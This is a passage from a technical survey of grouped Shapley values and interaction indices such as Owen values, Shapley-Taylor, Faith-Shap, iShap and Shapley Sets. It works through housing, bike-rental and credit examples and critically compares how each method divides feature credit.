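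Owen values avoid this because they always add up to the group Shapley value. When the groups are independent, these totals are the same under the marginal and conditional versions, but the individual Owen values can differ. In the example with a copy, the three Owen values are 0, 1/2 and 1/2 under the marginal version and 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 under the conditional one.

The two-step Shapley value, which Miroshnikov and colleagues use in their experiment on real data, also adds up to the group Shapley value. It first computes each feature's Shapley value in a game among the members of its own group. It then splits the difference between the group Shapley value and the sum of these values equally among the members. This takes less computation than the Owen value but can give credit to features the model doesn't use. For f = x₂x₃ with independent features, feature 1 gets 1/4 at (1, 1, 1) under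 this rule, although f doesn't depend on it and the Owen value gives it 0.

### Similar models with different explanations

Miroshnikov and colleagues focus mainly on another problem. Two models can make nearly the same predictions but have very different marginal scores. If x₁ and x₂ are almost equal, the models x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ make nearly the same predictions, but the marginal scores divide the credit equally between the two features in the first model and give it all to feature 1 in the second. A lender that retrains its model could therefore give applicants different reasons for nearly identical decisions.

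The researchers simulated data in which the outcome was 3x₂x₃ plus a little noise, and x₁ was nearly equal to x₂. They trained two kinds of tree-based model on 25,000 cases. The models' predictions differed by about 0.09 (root mean square), while their marginal Shapley values differed by 0.18 for x₁ and 0.19 for x₂. One model made almost no use of x₁, and the other used it heavily. Merging x₁ and x₂ into one group reduced the difference in Shapley values to 0.05.

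A second test used five models of the same kind, trained on datasets with slightly different noise, and compared their scores with those of the true function. The difference for feature 1 ranged from 0.07 to 0.67, but for the merged group it was at most about 0.04.

The effect was weaker in real data on credit card customers, where the researchers compared two models trained on 20 features. The features were less strongly dependent than in the simulations, and the two models were of similar types. Grouping still reduced the differences between the models' explanations, and it also changed the ranking of the features. In one model, the credit limit scored higher than any of the six monthly bill amounts, but the six bill amounts together scored higher than the credit limit.

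### Grouping by dependence or by meaning

The bill amounts illustrate the main argument for putting dependent features in the same group. When many features carry similar information, each may get a small share of the credit and miss the top ten, even if their combined contribution belongs there. Aas and colleagues make this argument for a mortgage model with 28 features, which summarise customers' balances and transactions. They clustered the features into twelve groups using pairwise rank correlations, then added up the Shapley values in each group.

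For one customer, group 12 raised the predicted risk of default more than any other group under the researchers' conditional estimates, but lowered it more than any other under the marginal ones. The researchers trust the conditional result because their method was more accurate in simulations that treated conditional scores as the truth, but that comparison cannot show which version to use. Miroshnikov and colleagues' results suggest several possible reasons for the reversal: dependence remaining between the groups, dependence within a group whose features interact with others, or errors in the estimates.

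The choice of dependence measure also affects the clusters. Miroshnikov and colleagues simulated seven variables in three independent groups, with the variables in a group linked by relations such as a sine wave and a circle. Clustering by ordinary correlation split the variables into six groups. The researchers recovered the correct three with the maximal information coefficient, which also detects nonlinear relations.

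Grouping dependent features helps under the marginal version too. If the engineered column x₁x₂ is in the same group as x₁ and x₂, the analyst always replaces all three together with values from one real case, so the model never receives a product that doesn't match its factors.

In their first paper, Jullum and colleagues recommend no single grouping and suggest that it may help to explain the same prediction with several. In the workshop paper, they prefer groups based on meaning, arguing that groups based on dependence have no practical meaning and are hard to learn from. A cluster of an applicant's age, account balance and number of transactions does not give the applicant a reason, even if it is statistically sound. For a mortgage model that uses a year of daily account balances, they grouped the balances by quarter. In one customer's scores, a steady decline in the third and fourth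 quarters raised the predicted risk more than the wild swings in the first.

Neighbouring quarters of an account are not independent, so the conditional version can credit one quarter for the information it carries about another. Grouping features by meaning does not solve this problem, and the analyst still has to choose between the two versions. Grouping features by dependence can hide an important distinction. If a sensitive attribute and its proxy always fall into the same cluster, an auditor cannot tell from the group's score which of them the model uses.

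A partial compromise is to nest the groups. Miroshnikov and colleagues extend Owen values and similar scores to a tree of groups within groups, which an analyst can build by dependence between features, by meaning, or by both. At every level, the subgroups' scores add up to the score of their group. An analyst could report the score for "personal information" to a customer and show an auditor how that score divides among clusters of related columns.

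## Longitude and latitude in a house price model

Nested Owen values still divide every interaction among groups and features. An interaction index instead gives sets of features scores of their own.

The California housing dataset, now a standard example, contains 20,640 records, according to the documentation of effector. Each record covers one small district and lists its median house value and eight features, including latitude and longitude. *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, from the documentation of shapiq, a Python library for interaction scores, compares two otherwise similar houses near the ocean. The one close to San Francisco costs $454,000, and the one far from any major hotspot costs $210,000. For the house near San Francisco, ordinary Shapley values give both coordinates a positive score. When pairs of features also get scores, longitude keeps a high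 score of its own, which reflects how close the house is to the ocean. Latitude's own score disappears, and the pair gets a score.

That page shows its scores only in a chart, but shapiq's *Visualization Catalog* lists the numerical scores for one record. The model uses boosted decision trees, and the software estimated the scores from 200 of the 256 possible sets of features.

| Item | Score |
|---|---|
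| Output with no features present | $205,800 |
| Longitude | +$133,500 |
| Latitude | −$49,300 |
| Longitude and latitude together | +$29,800 |
| Longitude and house age together | +$25,200 |

The scores for the two coordinates and their interaction add up to $114,000. The single-feature scores in this table are not ordinary Shapley values, because interactions have already been subtracted from them, by an amount that depends on the index.

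### The Shapley interaction index

The interaction term m({a, b}) describes a and b with all other features absent. The same formula works when a set T of other features is already present:

Δ({a, b}; T) = v(T ∪ {a, b}) − v(T ∪ {a}) − v(T ∪ {b}) + v(T)

For larger sets, the signs alternate over all subsets in the same way. The Shapley interaction index, which the game theorists Grabisch and Roubens put on an axiomatic footing in 1999, averages this quantity over T:

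I(S) = Σ |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! × Δ(S; T)

The sum runs over all sets T of features outside S. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) explains the weights with random orders. If we merge the members of S into one player and shuffle it among the other features, the weight of T is the probability that the features before the merged player are exactly those in T.

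In the three-feature product x₁x₂x₃, features 1 and 2 interact only if feature 3 is present. When the pair is treated as a single feature, feature 3 comes before it in half of the orders, so each pair gets a score of 1/2. For single features, the index is the ordinary Shapley value, which is 1/3 each. These single scores already add up to the output of 1, and the three pairs add another 3/2, so the index is not complete.

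The excess grows with the number of features in the interaction. In a term with t features, each pair gets 1/(t − 1) of the term. There are t(t − 1)/2 pairs, so their scores add up to t/2 times the term, or five times the term when it is a product of ten features.

*Union Shapley Value* (2025) links this index to the Merge Shapley value. Both include the same share of a term that contains all members of the group, but the interaction index leaves out terms that contain only some of them.

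### Three indices that add up to the output

An interaction index is complete if its scores for all sets up to a chosen size, called the order, add up to v(N) − v(∅). A complete index of order 2 scores only single features and pairs, so those scores must include the effects of larger interactions. Three complete indices do this in different ways.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, keep the Shapley interaction index for the largest sets and correct the scores of the smaller ones. Their n-Shapley values start from ordinary Shapley values at n = 1. At each step up to n, every set S with fewer than n features receives a correction:

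Φⁿ(S) = Φⁿ⁻¹(S) + B × Σ I(S ∪ K)

The sum runs over all sets K of n − |S| other features. B is the Bernoulli number with index n − |S|, which is −1/2 for index 1 and 1/6 for index 2. At order 2, the correction therefore subtracts half of each pair score from the score of each feature in the pair. In the product, each feature's score becomes 1/3 − 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2) = −1/6. At order 3, the corrections bring the scores of the single features and the pairs to 0, and the triple's score is 1. When n equals the number of features, the scores always equal the interaction terms m(T).

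The scores in shapiq's table are n-Shapley values of order 2. *TreeSHAP* users know them as SHAP interaction values, which *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced. That paper displays them as a matrix that splits each pair's score into two equal halves.

The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues gives every set below the chosen order its own interaction term and nothing else. Larger interactions go entirely to the sets of the top order, in equal parts. At order 2, single features in the product get 0 and each pair gets 1/3. The researchers argue that this matches intuition. In the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, one would expect a main effect of 1 for each feature and c/3 for each pair, and the index returns exactly that. Under n-Shapley values, the pairs get c/2 and the main effects are 1 − c/6, which turns negative when c exceeds 6.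 (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but its own formula gives 1 − c/6.)

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) fits the scores so that, for every set S, the scores of all the sets inside S add up as closely as possible to v(S). The fit must be exact for the empty set and the full set. For the other sets, it minimises the squared errors, using the same weights that yield Shapley values at order 1. In the product, let a be the score of each feature and b the score of each pair. The exact fit at the full set requires 3a + 3b = 1, so the error is a when one feature is present and a + 1/3 when two are. These errors have equal weight, which gives a = −1/6 and b = 1/2. The negative scores, which look odd because adding a feature never lowers the product, reduce the fitted value for two features to 1/6, compared with 1/3 under Shapley-Taylor and a true value of 0.

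| Scores up to pairs in x₁x₂x₃ | Each feature | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| n-Shapley values | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap part ways at four features. In x₁x₂x₃x₄, the pairs get 1/3 under n-Shapley values and 3/10 under Faith-Shap, and the single features get −1/4 and −1/5.

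Bordt and von Luxburg prove that all three complete indices recover the model's components if the model has no interactions above the chosen order. The indices differ only in how they assign larger interactions to smaller sets.

### Integrated Hessians

Integrated gradients have a counterpart for pairs, which Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, attribute to Janizek and colleagues. The idea is to apply the method twice. Feature i's integrated-gradients score is itself a function of the input, so one can compute feature j's integrated-gradients score for that function. With a zero baseline and i ≠ j, the result is

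IHᵢⱼ = xᵢxⱼ ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f(αβx)/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

The second derivatives of a function form its Hessian matrix, hence the name Integrated Hessians. The scores are complete, because each application is.

In the three-feature product, each feature scores 1/3. The second application divides each third into three equal parts, so each feature keeps 1/9 and each pair gets 2/9 when we add both directions. Each feature receives individual credit although none of them does anything alone, which Baniecki and colleagues call leakage. At input (1, 1), their example x₁ + x₁x₂² has an individual effect of 1 for feature 1 and an interaction of 1. Integrated Hessians give feature 1 a score of 10/9, feature 2 a score of 4/9 and the interaction only 4/9. They find the same problem in a small transformer that adds integers. A minus sign should have no effect without the number after it, but Integrated Hessians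 give it an effect of its own.

The method also fails for ordinary ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Users have to change the architecture, and the method takes a lot of compute for large inputs.

Integrated Hessians share the useful property of integrated gradients. If one variable moves all the members of a group along the original path, that variable's interaction with another feature is the sum of the members' interactions with it. Merging features 1 and 2 of the product gives t²x₃, whose interaction score is 4/9, the same as 2/9 + 2/9. This is still less than half of the output, even though the whole output comes from the interaction.

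### Leaving cross-group terms undivided

Pair scores reveal exactly what a summed score does. For all three Shapley-based complete indices of order 2, a feature's ordinary Shapley value is its single score plus half of each pair score that involves it. Baniecki and colleagues prove this relation, and it also follows from symmetry. Within any one interaction, all features get equal single scores and all pairs get equal pair scores, so dividing each pair score in half gives every feature the same total. Adding up over a group G gives

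summed score of G = single scores in G + pair scores inside G + ½ × pair scores that cross the boundary of G

Summing the Shapley values of longitude and latitude therefore credits location with half of its interactions with income, house age and the other features. It is more honest to report the within-group part as one number and list the cross-group terms separately, without assigning them to either group.

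shapiq's *SHAP-IQ with scikit-learn* prints all 28 pair scores for another district, so we can do this in full. Here latitude has an ordinary Shapley value of +$14,800 and longitude one of −$25,600, which gives location a summed score of −$10,800. Converting to n-Shapley values of order 2 yields +$25,600 for latitude, −$18,700 for longitude and −$4,400 for the pair, so the within-group part is +$2,400. The twelve pairs that join a coordinate to another feature total −$26,500. On these figures, location on its own slightly raises the price, and the summed score is negative only because it includes half of the cross-group terms.

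But the cross-group terms deserve suspicion. All seven pairs that involve the district's population score between −$1,800 and −$2,400, which looks more like a common error than like seven real interactions. If the software's value for v(∅) were about $14,600 too low compared with its other values, every pair score would be too low by a seventh of that amount, which would produce this pattern. Correcting for it changes the report considerably:

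| Part of the location score | As printed | With v(∅) raised by $14,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Within the group | +$2,400 | −$13,700 |
| Cross-group pairs, undivided | −$26,500 | −$1,500 |
| Summed score | −$10,800 | −$14,500 |

The correction is an inference from the printed numbers, but it shows how a small error in one value, repeated over twelve pairs, can look like a large interaction. The summed score is less sensitive because the errors in its parts mostly cancel.

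### When pair scores miss the interaction between groups

The sum of the cross-group pair scores may not equal the interaction between two groups. In the three-feature product with groups {1, 2} and {3}, treating each group as a single player gives a product of two players, whose interaction is 1. Under Shapley-Taylor, the two cross-group pairs add up to only 2/3. The remaining 1/3 goes to the pair {1, 2}, so the index assigns that group a contribution of its own even though the group alone does nothing.

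The indices that assign 1/2 to each pair do reach 1 here, but only because the product has three features. With four, divided into two pairs, they overshoot:

| Sum of cross-group pair scores | {1, 2} and {3} in x₁x₂x₃ | {1, 2} and {3, 4} in x₁x₂x₃x₄ |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction with the groups as players | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index, n-Shapley values | 1 | 4/3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2/3 | 2/3 |
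| Faith-Shap | 1 | 6/5 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1 | 1 |

The Banzhaf interaction index gives every set T the same weight and gets both cases right. It does so because of a property listed by Tsai and colleagues, which extends the Banzhaf value's rule for merging two players to interactions. As with single features, the property fails for larger groups. In the four-feature product, the pairwise interactions between {1, 2, 3} and {4} add up to 3/4.

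A direct calculation avoids the problem and needs only four values of v. The group's own part is the group-alone effect, v(G) − v(∅), and the other features have a corresponding part, v(N∖G) − v(∅). What remains of the output is the interaction between the two sides:

v(N) − v(G) − v(N∖G) + v(∅)

This term counts every interaction that crosses the boundary, whatever its size, once and in full. Adding it to the group's own part gives the group-removal effect. In the product, the group {1, 2} has an own part of 0 and a shared part of 1. In the model where any one of the three features is enough, the own part is 1 and the shared part is −1. The two parts therefore distinguish these models, which Shapley scores cannot do. However, the shared term does not show which outside features are involved. To find out, an analyst can divide the remaining features into groups too, which requires 2ᵏ values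 for k groups.

### How far a model is from additive

Sometimes it is enough to warn readers that Shapley values leave information out. *Shapley Residuals*, by Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, measures how much they leave out. It represents each set of features as a corner of a cube with one dimension per feature. Each edge joins a set to the same set with one more feature, and is assigned the resulting change in v.

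In an additive model, a feature causes the same change on all its edges. For any other model, the method keeps feature i's changes, sets all other edges to zero, and finds the game whose edge changes are closest to this pattern in squared error. That game's value at the full set is the Shapley value of i, and the pattern minus the game's edge changes is the Shapley residual.

The paper compares x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at input (1, 1, 1), using a value function that is zero when no features are present. Every Shapley value is 1 in both models. All residuals are zero in the first model. In the second, feature 1's residual is zero, but the residuals for features 2 and 3 are each half as long as the original pattern of changes. The best fit gives 1/2 on edges where adding feature 2 changes the value by 0, and 3/2 on edges where it changes the value by 2.

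A group's residual is the sum of its members' residuals, added edge by edge. For {2, 3}, the members' errors cancel, so the group's residual is zero. A group's residual is zero exactly when the group has no interactions with features outside it, which is also when all four readings of its credit agree. A zero residual therefore confirms that the sum is valid. A large residual doesn't show which outside features are involved or the direction of the interaction. For example, the product and its "at least one" counterpart have residuals of the same length.

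The conditional value function turns correlations into interactions, so even an additive model can have residuals. For example, if the model is x₁ + 3x₂ and the features are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation α, both residuals at (1, 1) have length 2α. The exact calculation requires every edge of the cube, or 1,024 edges for eight features and about ten million for twenty.

### Negative interactions and directed ones

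Two recent proposals start from the same breakdown of a Shapley value into pairs but change it in different ways.

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, rewrite the Shapley value as the feature's effect alone plus a weighted sum of its interactions Δ({i, j}; T) with every other feature. The weights in their formula are half of the Shapley-Taylor weights, so this is the relation from the housing example in another form. Their concern is that negative interactions, which are common when features are redundant, pull scores down. They illustrate it with

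max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈)

where every feature is 0 or 1. Feature 8 can produce 7 and feature 4 only 4, yet feature 8 has the lower Shapley value, 2.5 against 3.25, because three other features can almost replace it. The researchers propose to drop the negative interactions from the sum, which gives the two features scores of 7 and 4.

This abandons completeness and makes sums for groups much worse. Features 5 to 8 now score 6, 6, 6 and 7, a total of 25, although together they never add more than 7 to the output. Their ordinary Shapley values add up to 7 because the two maxima do not interact. The new scores may suit someone who wants to know which single features could have produced a result, but they are unsuitable for adding up into a concept's score.

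Baniecki and colleagues keep completeness and add a direction with meta-attributions, which measure how much feature j contributes to the score of feature i. They keep feature i present, treat its score as the payoff of a game among the other features, and compute the Shapley value of j in that game. Feature i's own effect is its score when all other features are absent. This effect and the Shapley values of the other features add up to the original score of i, whichever attribution method produced it.

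For x₁ + x₁x₂² at (1, 1), meta-attributions based on integrated gradients give 1 to feature 1 alone and 0 to feature 2 alone, so none of the interaction leaks into the single-feature terms. The influence of feature 2 on feature 1's score accounts for 1/3 of the interaction, and the influence of feature 1 on feature 2's score accounts for the other 2/3. If the underlying scores are Shapley values, the two directions are always equal and add up to the Shapley-Taylor score of the pair. Meta-attributions therefore share that index's problem with groups. In the three-feature product, the terms between {1, 2} and {3} again total 2/3.

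The paper also applies the method to language models. In Gemma 3, for a prompt about a vegan recipe, the method picks out a link between "honey" and "butter" that single-word scores cannot show. The paper describes this part as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts, without the deletion tests that a strict comparison would need.

### Blocks as players in robot policies

In *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), by Kim and Park, the players are blocks from the start. The model controls a simulated robot arm using two cameras, readings of the arm's position and a written instruction. Kim and Park divide each run into three to six phases according to changes in the arm's movements. A block is one kind of input during one phase, and v is the probability that the robot completes its task when average or empty inputs replace those in all absent blocks. They rerun the whole task each time because an early mistake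 changes the later inputs.

They then average Δ for pairs of blocks from different phases over sampled sets of other blocks. They state that this average does not approximate the Shapley interaction index. Across 30 tasks, about 31% of the pairs had negative interactions, which suggests that later information can make up for missing earlier information. In those pairs, the later block added 0.025 to the success rate when the earlier block was intact and 0.082 when it was not.

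That comparison partly follows from the selection, because a negative interaction means that the later block helps more when the earlier one is absent. A test on fresh samples, which is better evidence, found that the pairs chosen as complementary kept an average interaction of +0.182, while those chosen as redundant averaged −0.066 and controls stayed near zero. These results all come from one model in one simulator, with phases based on a single successful run per task. Still, the design avoids adding up interactions between pixels or words, because each interaction is between the blocks the researchers want to discuss.

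### Cost, number of terms and disagreement

Exact interaction scores require the same 2ⁿ values of v as exact Shapley values. *shapiq*, by Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, offers faster exact methods for decision trees and sampling methods for other models. There are also more interaction scores than Shapley values to report. Eight features have 36 scores for sets of up to two features and 162 for sets of up to four, and a hundred features have 5,050 for sets of up to two.

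An explanation that stops at pairs can miss large interactions. In shapiq's *Getting Started*, which includes interactions of up to four features on the housing data, three of the ten largest items are sets of three features. One of them combines income, the average number of bedrooms and latitude, with a score of −$32,000. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) found that longitude's own score shrinks when the explanation includes higher orders, and that interactions of six or seven features were virtually absent in one of its examples. Bordt and von Luxburg, by contrast, found very high orders of interaction in a random forest that predicts income. They suggest raising n and checking whether the scores change, since n-Shapley values of different orders differ only if the model has interactions above the lower order.

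If it does, the choice of index can determine whether the model appears additive or interactive. For example, a majority vote among three features outputs 1 if at least two are present. Shapley-Taylor gives 0 to each feature and 1/3 to each pair, so the vote appears to be pure interaction. n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap give 1/3 to each feature and 0 to each pair, so it appears purely additive. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the Shapley interaction index's zero pair scores a defect, because a majority needs at least two features.

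Tsai and colleagues give an example that favours their own index, Faith-Shap. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1 unit and each pair loses 0.1 through friction, so the pair score should be close to −0.1. Faith-Shap gives −0.091. The Shapley interaction index gives 0, and Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1, because it assigns nothing to single people and must share the whole output of 5.5 among the 55 pairs.

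The estimated interaction between longitude and latitude also depends on the method. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025) compares two methods on the California data. The interaction accounts for 16% of the variance in the model's output under TreeSHAP, but only 4% under TreeHFD, which keeps interactions nearly uncorrelated with main effects. Under TreeHFD, longitude's main effect has a clear peak at San Francisco, and the main effects also capture the lower prices in northern and eastern California. TreeSHAP puts part of both patterns into the interaction. The claim that location matters mainly as a combination of coordinates therefore depends partly on how the interaction is separated from the main effects.

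## Choosing groups by their interactions in a bike rental model

When features in a group interact a lot with features outside it, an analyst can report that interaction separately or change the groups. The earlier examples grouped features by their meaning, by how a column was coded, or by correlations in the data. Two methods, iShap and Shapley Sets, instead search for groups whose separate effects add up to the output, exactly or approximately.

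### Ten features in seven parts

*Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) introduces iShap using the example of a model that predicts bike rentals from ten features of a day. For one Saturday, the model predicts high demand. Under ordinary Shapley values, the season and the humidity raise the prediction and the mild temperature lowers it, which the researchers find counterintuitive. The full list of interaction terms m(T) is no easier to read, because 751 of the 1,024 feature sets have non-zero terms.

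iShap divides the ten features into seven parts. Season, humidity and temperature form one part, weekday and wind speed form another, and the other five features stay single. The researchers interpret the two larger parts as a dry and relatively warm day for winter, and a Saturday with little wind. (The day is in October, so "winter" is a loose description.)

The paper's supplement lists enough interaction terms to work out the group-alone effect of each part:

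| Part | Members' separate effects | Interaction inside the part | Group-alone effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season, humidity, temperature | +200 | +423 | +623 |
| Weekday, wind speed | +182 | +42 | +223 |
| Month | +112 | – | +112 |
| Felt temperature | +66 | – | +66 |
| Weather conditions | +27 | – | +27 |
| Holiday | +7 | – | +7 |
| Working day | −16 | – | −16 |

About two-thirds of the first part's effect comes from interaction, mainly between season and temperature (+259) and among all three features (+149). iShap's own score for each part is that part's group Shapley value. iShap also reports how much of the part's effect comes from interaction among its features.

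### How iShap chooses the parts

If v(∅) = 0, iShap looks for the partition that minimises

(f(x) − Σ v(S))² + λ × Σ |S|(|S| − 1)/2

where both sums run over the parts S. The first term is the squared gap between the output and the total of the group-alone effects. The second counts the pairs of features that share a part. The seven parts contain four such pairs, while a single part with all ten features would contain 45. Without this penalty, the single part would always be optimal, because v(N) equals f(x). The analyst chooses λ, and its effect depends on the units of the output. Counting rentals in hundreds would shrink the first term by a factor of 10,000 and leave the second unchanged.

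Ten features have 115,975 possible partitions, so iShap first tests which pairs interact. It takes many records from the data and gives each feature an even chance of switching to its value on the day in question. For any pair of features, the model's outputs fall into four sets: both features switched, only the first, only the second, or neither. If the two features don't interact, the averages for "both" and "neither" have the same sum as the other two averages. Welch's t-test, which allows the sets to have different variances, checks whether the sums differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, iShap links the two features. It puts features in the same part of a partition only if a path of links joins them.

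All 45 tests use the same batch of outputs, which saves computation. But each test uses an interaction averaged over all sets of other features, as in the Banzhaf interaction index. This average can be zero even if the features interact. In the three-feature majority vote from the previous section, two features reinforce each other when the third is absent and substitute for each other when it is present. These effects cancel in the average, so the test finds no links and iShap keeps all three features separate. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the test can wrongly rule out some pairs.

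The exact version of iShap then tries every permitted partition, which can be done within an hour for up to 32 features. The greedy version starts with single features and repeatedly merges the two parts whose merger improves the objective most. It can handle hundreds of features.

### Interactions that cancel

The gap in the objective equals the sum of all interaction terms that cross a border between parts, so large positive and negative terms can cancel and leave a small gap. The bike example has many large crossing terms, including −153 for month and temperature, −122 for month and felt temperature, and +151 for humidity and felt temperature. Of the 41 crossing pairs, the 40 other than felt temperature and wind speed have terms that sum to −161. Their absolute values sum to 952, compared with 329 for the four pairs inside the parts.

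The month feature adds 112 rentals on its own, but its pair terms with other features total −190. So if we count only single and pair terms, removing month from the full input would raise the prediction by 78. The seven parts summarize this prediction compactly, but they are far from independent of one another.

Grouping the features by meaning leaves about as little pairwise interaction between groups as iShap's seven parts do. With the five calendar features in one group and the five weather features in another, the interactions between pairs that cross groups sum to +92, and their absolute values sum to 865. This comparison favours the larger groups, which contain 20 of the pairs rather than four, and it leaves out interactions of three or more features.

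### How accurate the parts are

Xu and colleagues first tested iShap on random functions with known groups. Each function was a sum of products or sines, with every feature in exactly one group. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the true groups and reports few false ones. iShap was more accurate than n-Shapley values on functions with up to ten features. Beyond that, computing n-Shapley values took longer than the limit of ten minutes per explanation. The test for interactions raised the F1 score by 47% for the greedy search and 20% for the exact one, and reduced running time by 53% and 95%, respectively.

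A second experiment used seven real datasets and five kinds of model. The researchers combined two records by taking each feature at random from one or the other, then predicted the model's output for the combined record by adding up scores from the two original records' explanations. On a credit dataset, iShap's predictions reached an R² of 0.9 (1 is perfect), while Shapley values, n-Shapley values and LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, reached 0.6 to 0.7. For support vector machines and random forests, iShap's R² was above 0.9.

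However, if a mixture split one of iShap's parts between the two records, the researchers drew another mixture. Under this rule, a method that put all features in one part would score perfectly, because the only mixtures allowed would be the original records. Some of iShap's lead may therefore come from the rule. The conference version of the paper (Xu, Cueppers and Vreeken, 2025) adds a user study suggesting that people find iShap's explanations more interpretable and trustworthy, though this doesn't show that the parts are right.

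In the paper's medical example, a model predicts survival for a 55-year-old Covid-19 patient with diabetes and hypertension. The Shapley values of age, diabetes and hypertension add up to 31.6 percentage points, while iShap gives the three a joint effect of 28.8 points, of which 18.6 come from interaction. The researchers say the interaction arises because the patient's relative youth makes the two illnesses less harmful.

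That fits diabetes, which has an effect of −4.7 on its own and an interaction of +4.8 with age, but not hypertension, whose own effect is only −0.3 and whose interaction with age is +7.8. At this age, hypertension appears to raise the predicted chance of survival. A doctor would want to know this before trusting the model, but the joint score doesn't show it.

### Shapley Sets

In *Shapley Sets*, Sivill and Flach (2023) look for groups in the whole model instead of in one prediction. They call a group non-separable if the model cannot be written as a sum of functions that divide the group's features between them. Their algorithm, adapted from a method for large optimisation problems, checks whether two sets of features A and B interact by comparing v(A ∪ B) with v(A) + v(B), again with v(∅) = 0.

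Take f = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅, with every input at 1 and a zero baseline:

1. Feature 1 alone has value 0, the other four together have value 2, and all five have value 3. The values do not add up, so feature 1 interacts with at least one of the others.
2. The algorithm splits the others into {2, 3} and {4, 5}. Feature 1 interacts with the first half but not the second, so one check clears both features 4 and 5.
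3. Splitting {2, 3} shows that feature 1 interacts with feature 2 only. The two form a group.
4. The group {1, 2} has value 1 and {3, 4, 5} has value 2, which add up to 3. The group is complete.
5. The same procedure puts features 3 and 4 together and leaves feature 5 alone.

Finding one interacting feature among n takes about log₂ n halvings, so the number of checks grows as n log n. For 1,000 features, n log₂ n is about 10,000, whereas testing every pair would take 499,500 checks. In practice, the algorithm runs its checks on randomly chosen records and ignores differences below a threshold.

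Each group's score is its group-alone effect, which here is 1 for each of {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}. Scoring discovered groups this way goes back at least to Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) introduced in *How does this interaction affect me?* According to *H-Sets* (2026), Archipelago first isolates "feature islands" and then measures what each adds to the baseline.

Sivill and Flach prove that for non-separable groups, the group-alone effect equals the group Shapley value. The model is additive across these groups, so with a fixed baseline the summed score also equals this value. Shapley Sets therefore finds groups whose summed scores already match their group-alone effects, rather than correcting the sums.

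The experiments are weaker evidence for Shapley Sets than they appear. On three invented functions of seven features, Shapley Sets had an average error of 0, and Shapley values had errors of 0.34, 1.14 and 0.54. But the researchers defined the correct score of each feature as the value of its whole group. Both features of 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1) should therefore score 2, and Shapley values of 1 each count as wrong even though they add up correctly. The error of 0 shows that the algorithm found the right groups.

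A test with correlated data is more informative. Adding an unused copy of one feature raised the error of conditional Shapley values from 0.073 to 0.150, while the error of Shapley Sets barely changed, from 0.071 to 0.074. Shapley Sets put the copy in the same group as the feature it duplicated.

The paper also tests the methods on three real datasets by removing the top-ranked feature or group and measuring how close the prediction comes to the baseline. On the Boston housing data, the remaining distance was 0.007 to 0.020 for Shapley Sets and about 0.046 for two common Shapley methods. However, Shapley Sets could remove a whole group, while the other methods removed one feature. The paper reports that Shapley Sets did best on all three datasets, but its table lists 0.010 for TreeSHAP on the diabetes data and 0.050 at best for Shapley Sets. The 0.010 may be a misprint for 0.100, since the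 spread printed beside it is 0.082.

### The two methods on one function

iShap can find the same groups in x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅, but not at every input. The table gives its objective for four partitions at two inputs, again with a zero baseline:

| Partition | At (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | At (1, 1, 1, −1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Five single features | 4 | 0 |
| {1, 2} and three single features | 1 + λ | 1 + λ |
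| {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5} | 2λ | 2λ |
| All five together | 10λ | 10λ |

At the first input, iShap chooses the correct groups if λ is below 1. At the second, x₁x₂ contributes 1 and x₃x₄ contributes −1, so the interactions cancel and iShap leaves all five features ungrouped for any positive λ. Their Shapley values are ½, ½, −½, −½ and 1. The t-test can still link the right pairs, and iShap returns the graph of these links along with the scores, so a careful reader could notice them. Shapley Sets keeps the correct groups and scores them 1, −1 and 1.

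iShap's focus on one prediction can also be an advantage. If features 3 and 4 are both at their baseline values, they do not affect the prediction, and iShap leaves them single. Shapley Sets still reports them as a pair with a score of 0. But an analyst who wants to compare applicants, or average a group's score over many days, needs groups that stay the same from one input to the next, and iShap does not guarantee this.

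### When the groups match no concept

The bike example also shows that these groups may bear little resemblance to concepts. People have no name for "weekday and wind speed". The five weather features are spread over four groups, two of which also contain calendar features, so no combination of groups gives a score for the weather alone. Temperature and felt temperature are in different groups, even though they measure almost the same thing.

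Groups can also become too large to explain anything. Sivill and Flach give the example of x₁x₂x₃, for which their method returns one group containing every feature. That group's score is just the change in output from the baseline. A chain of small interactions has the same effect. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄, no term has more than two features, but all four features end up in one group. Under the conditional value function, correlations also link features. The function x₁ + 2x₂x₃ separates into {1} and {2, 3}, but if feature 1 is a multiple of feature 2, the conditional version puts all three in one group.

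A higher threshold excludes weak interactions, which breaks up such groups. Sivill and Flach found that with the conditional version, the groups varied widely with the threshold, and they had no principled way to set it.

### Splitting the data or restricting the model

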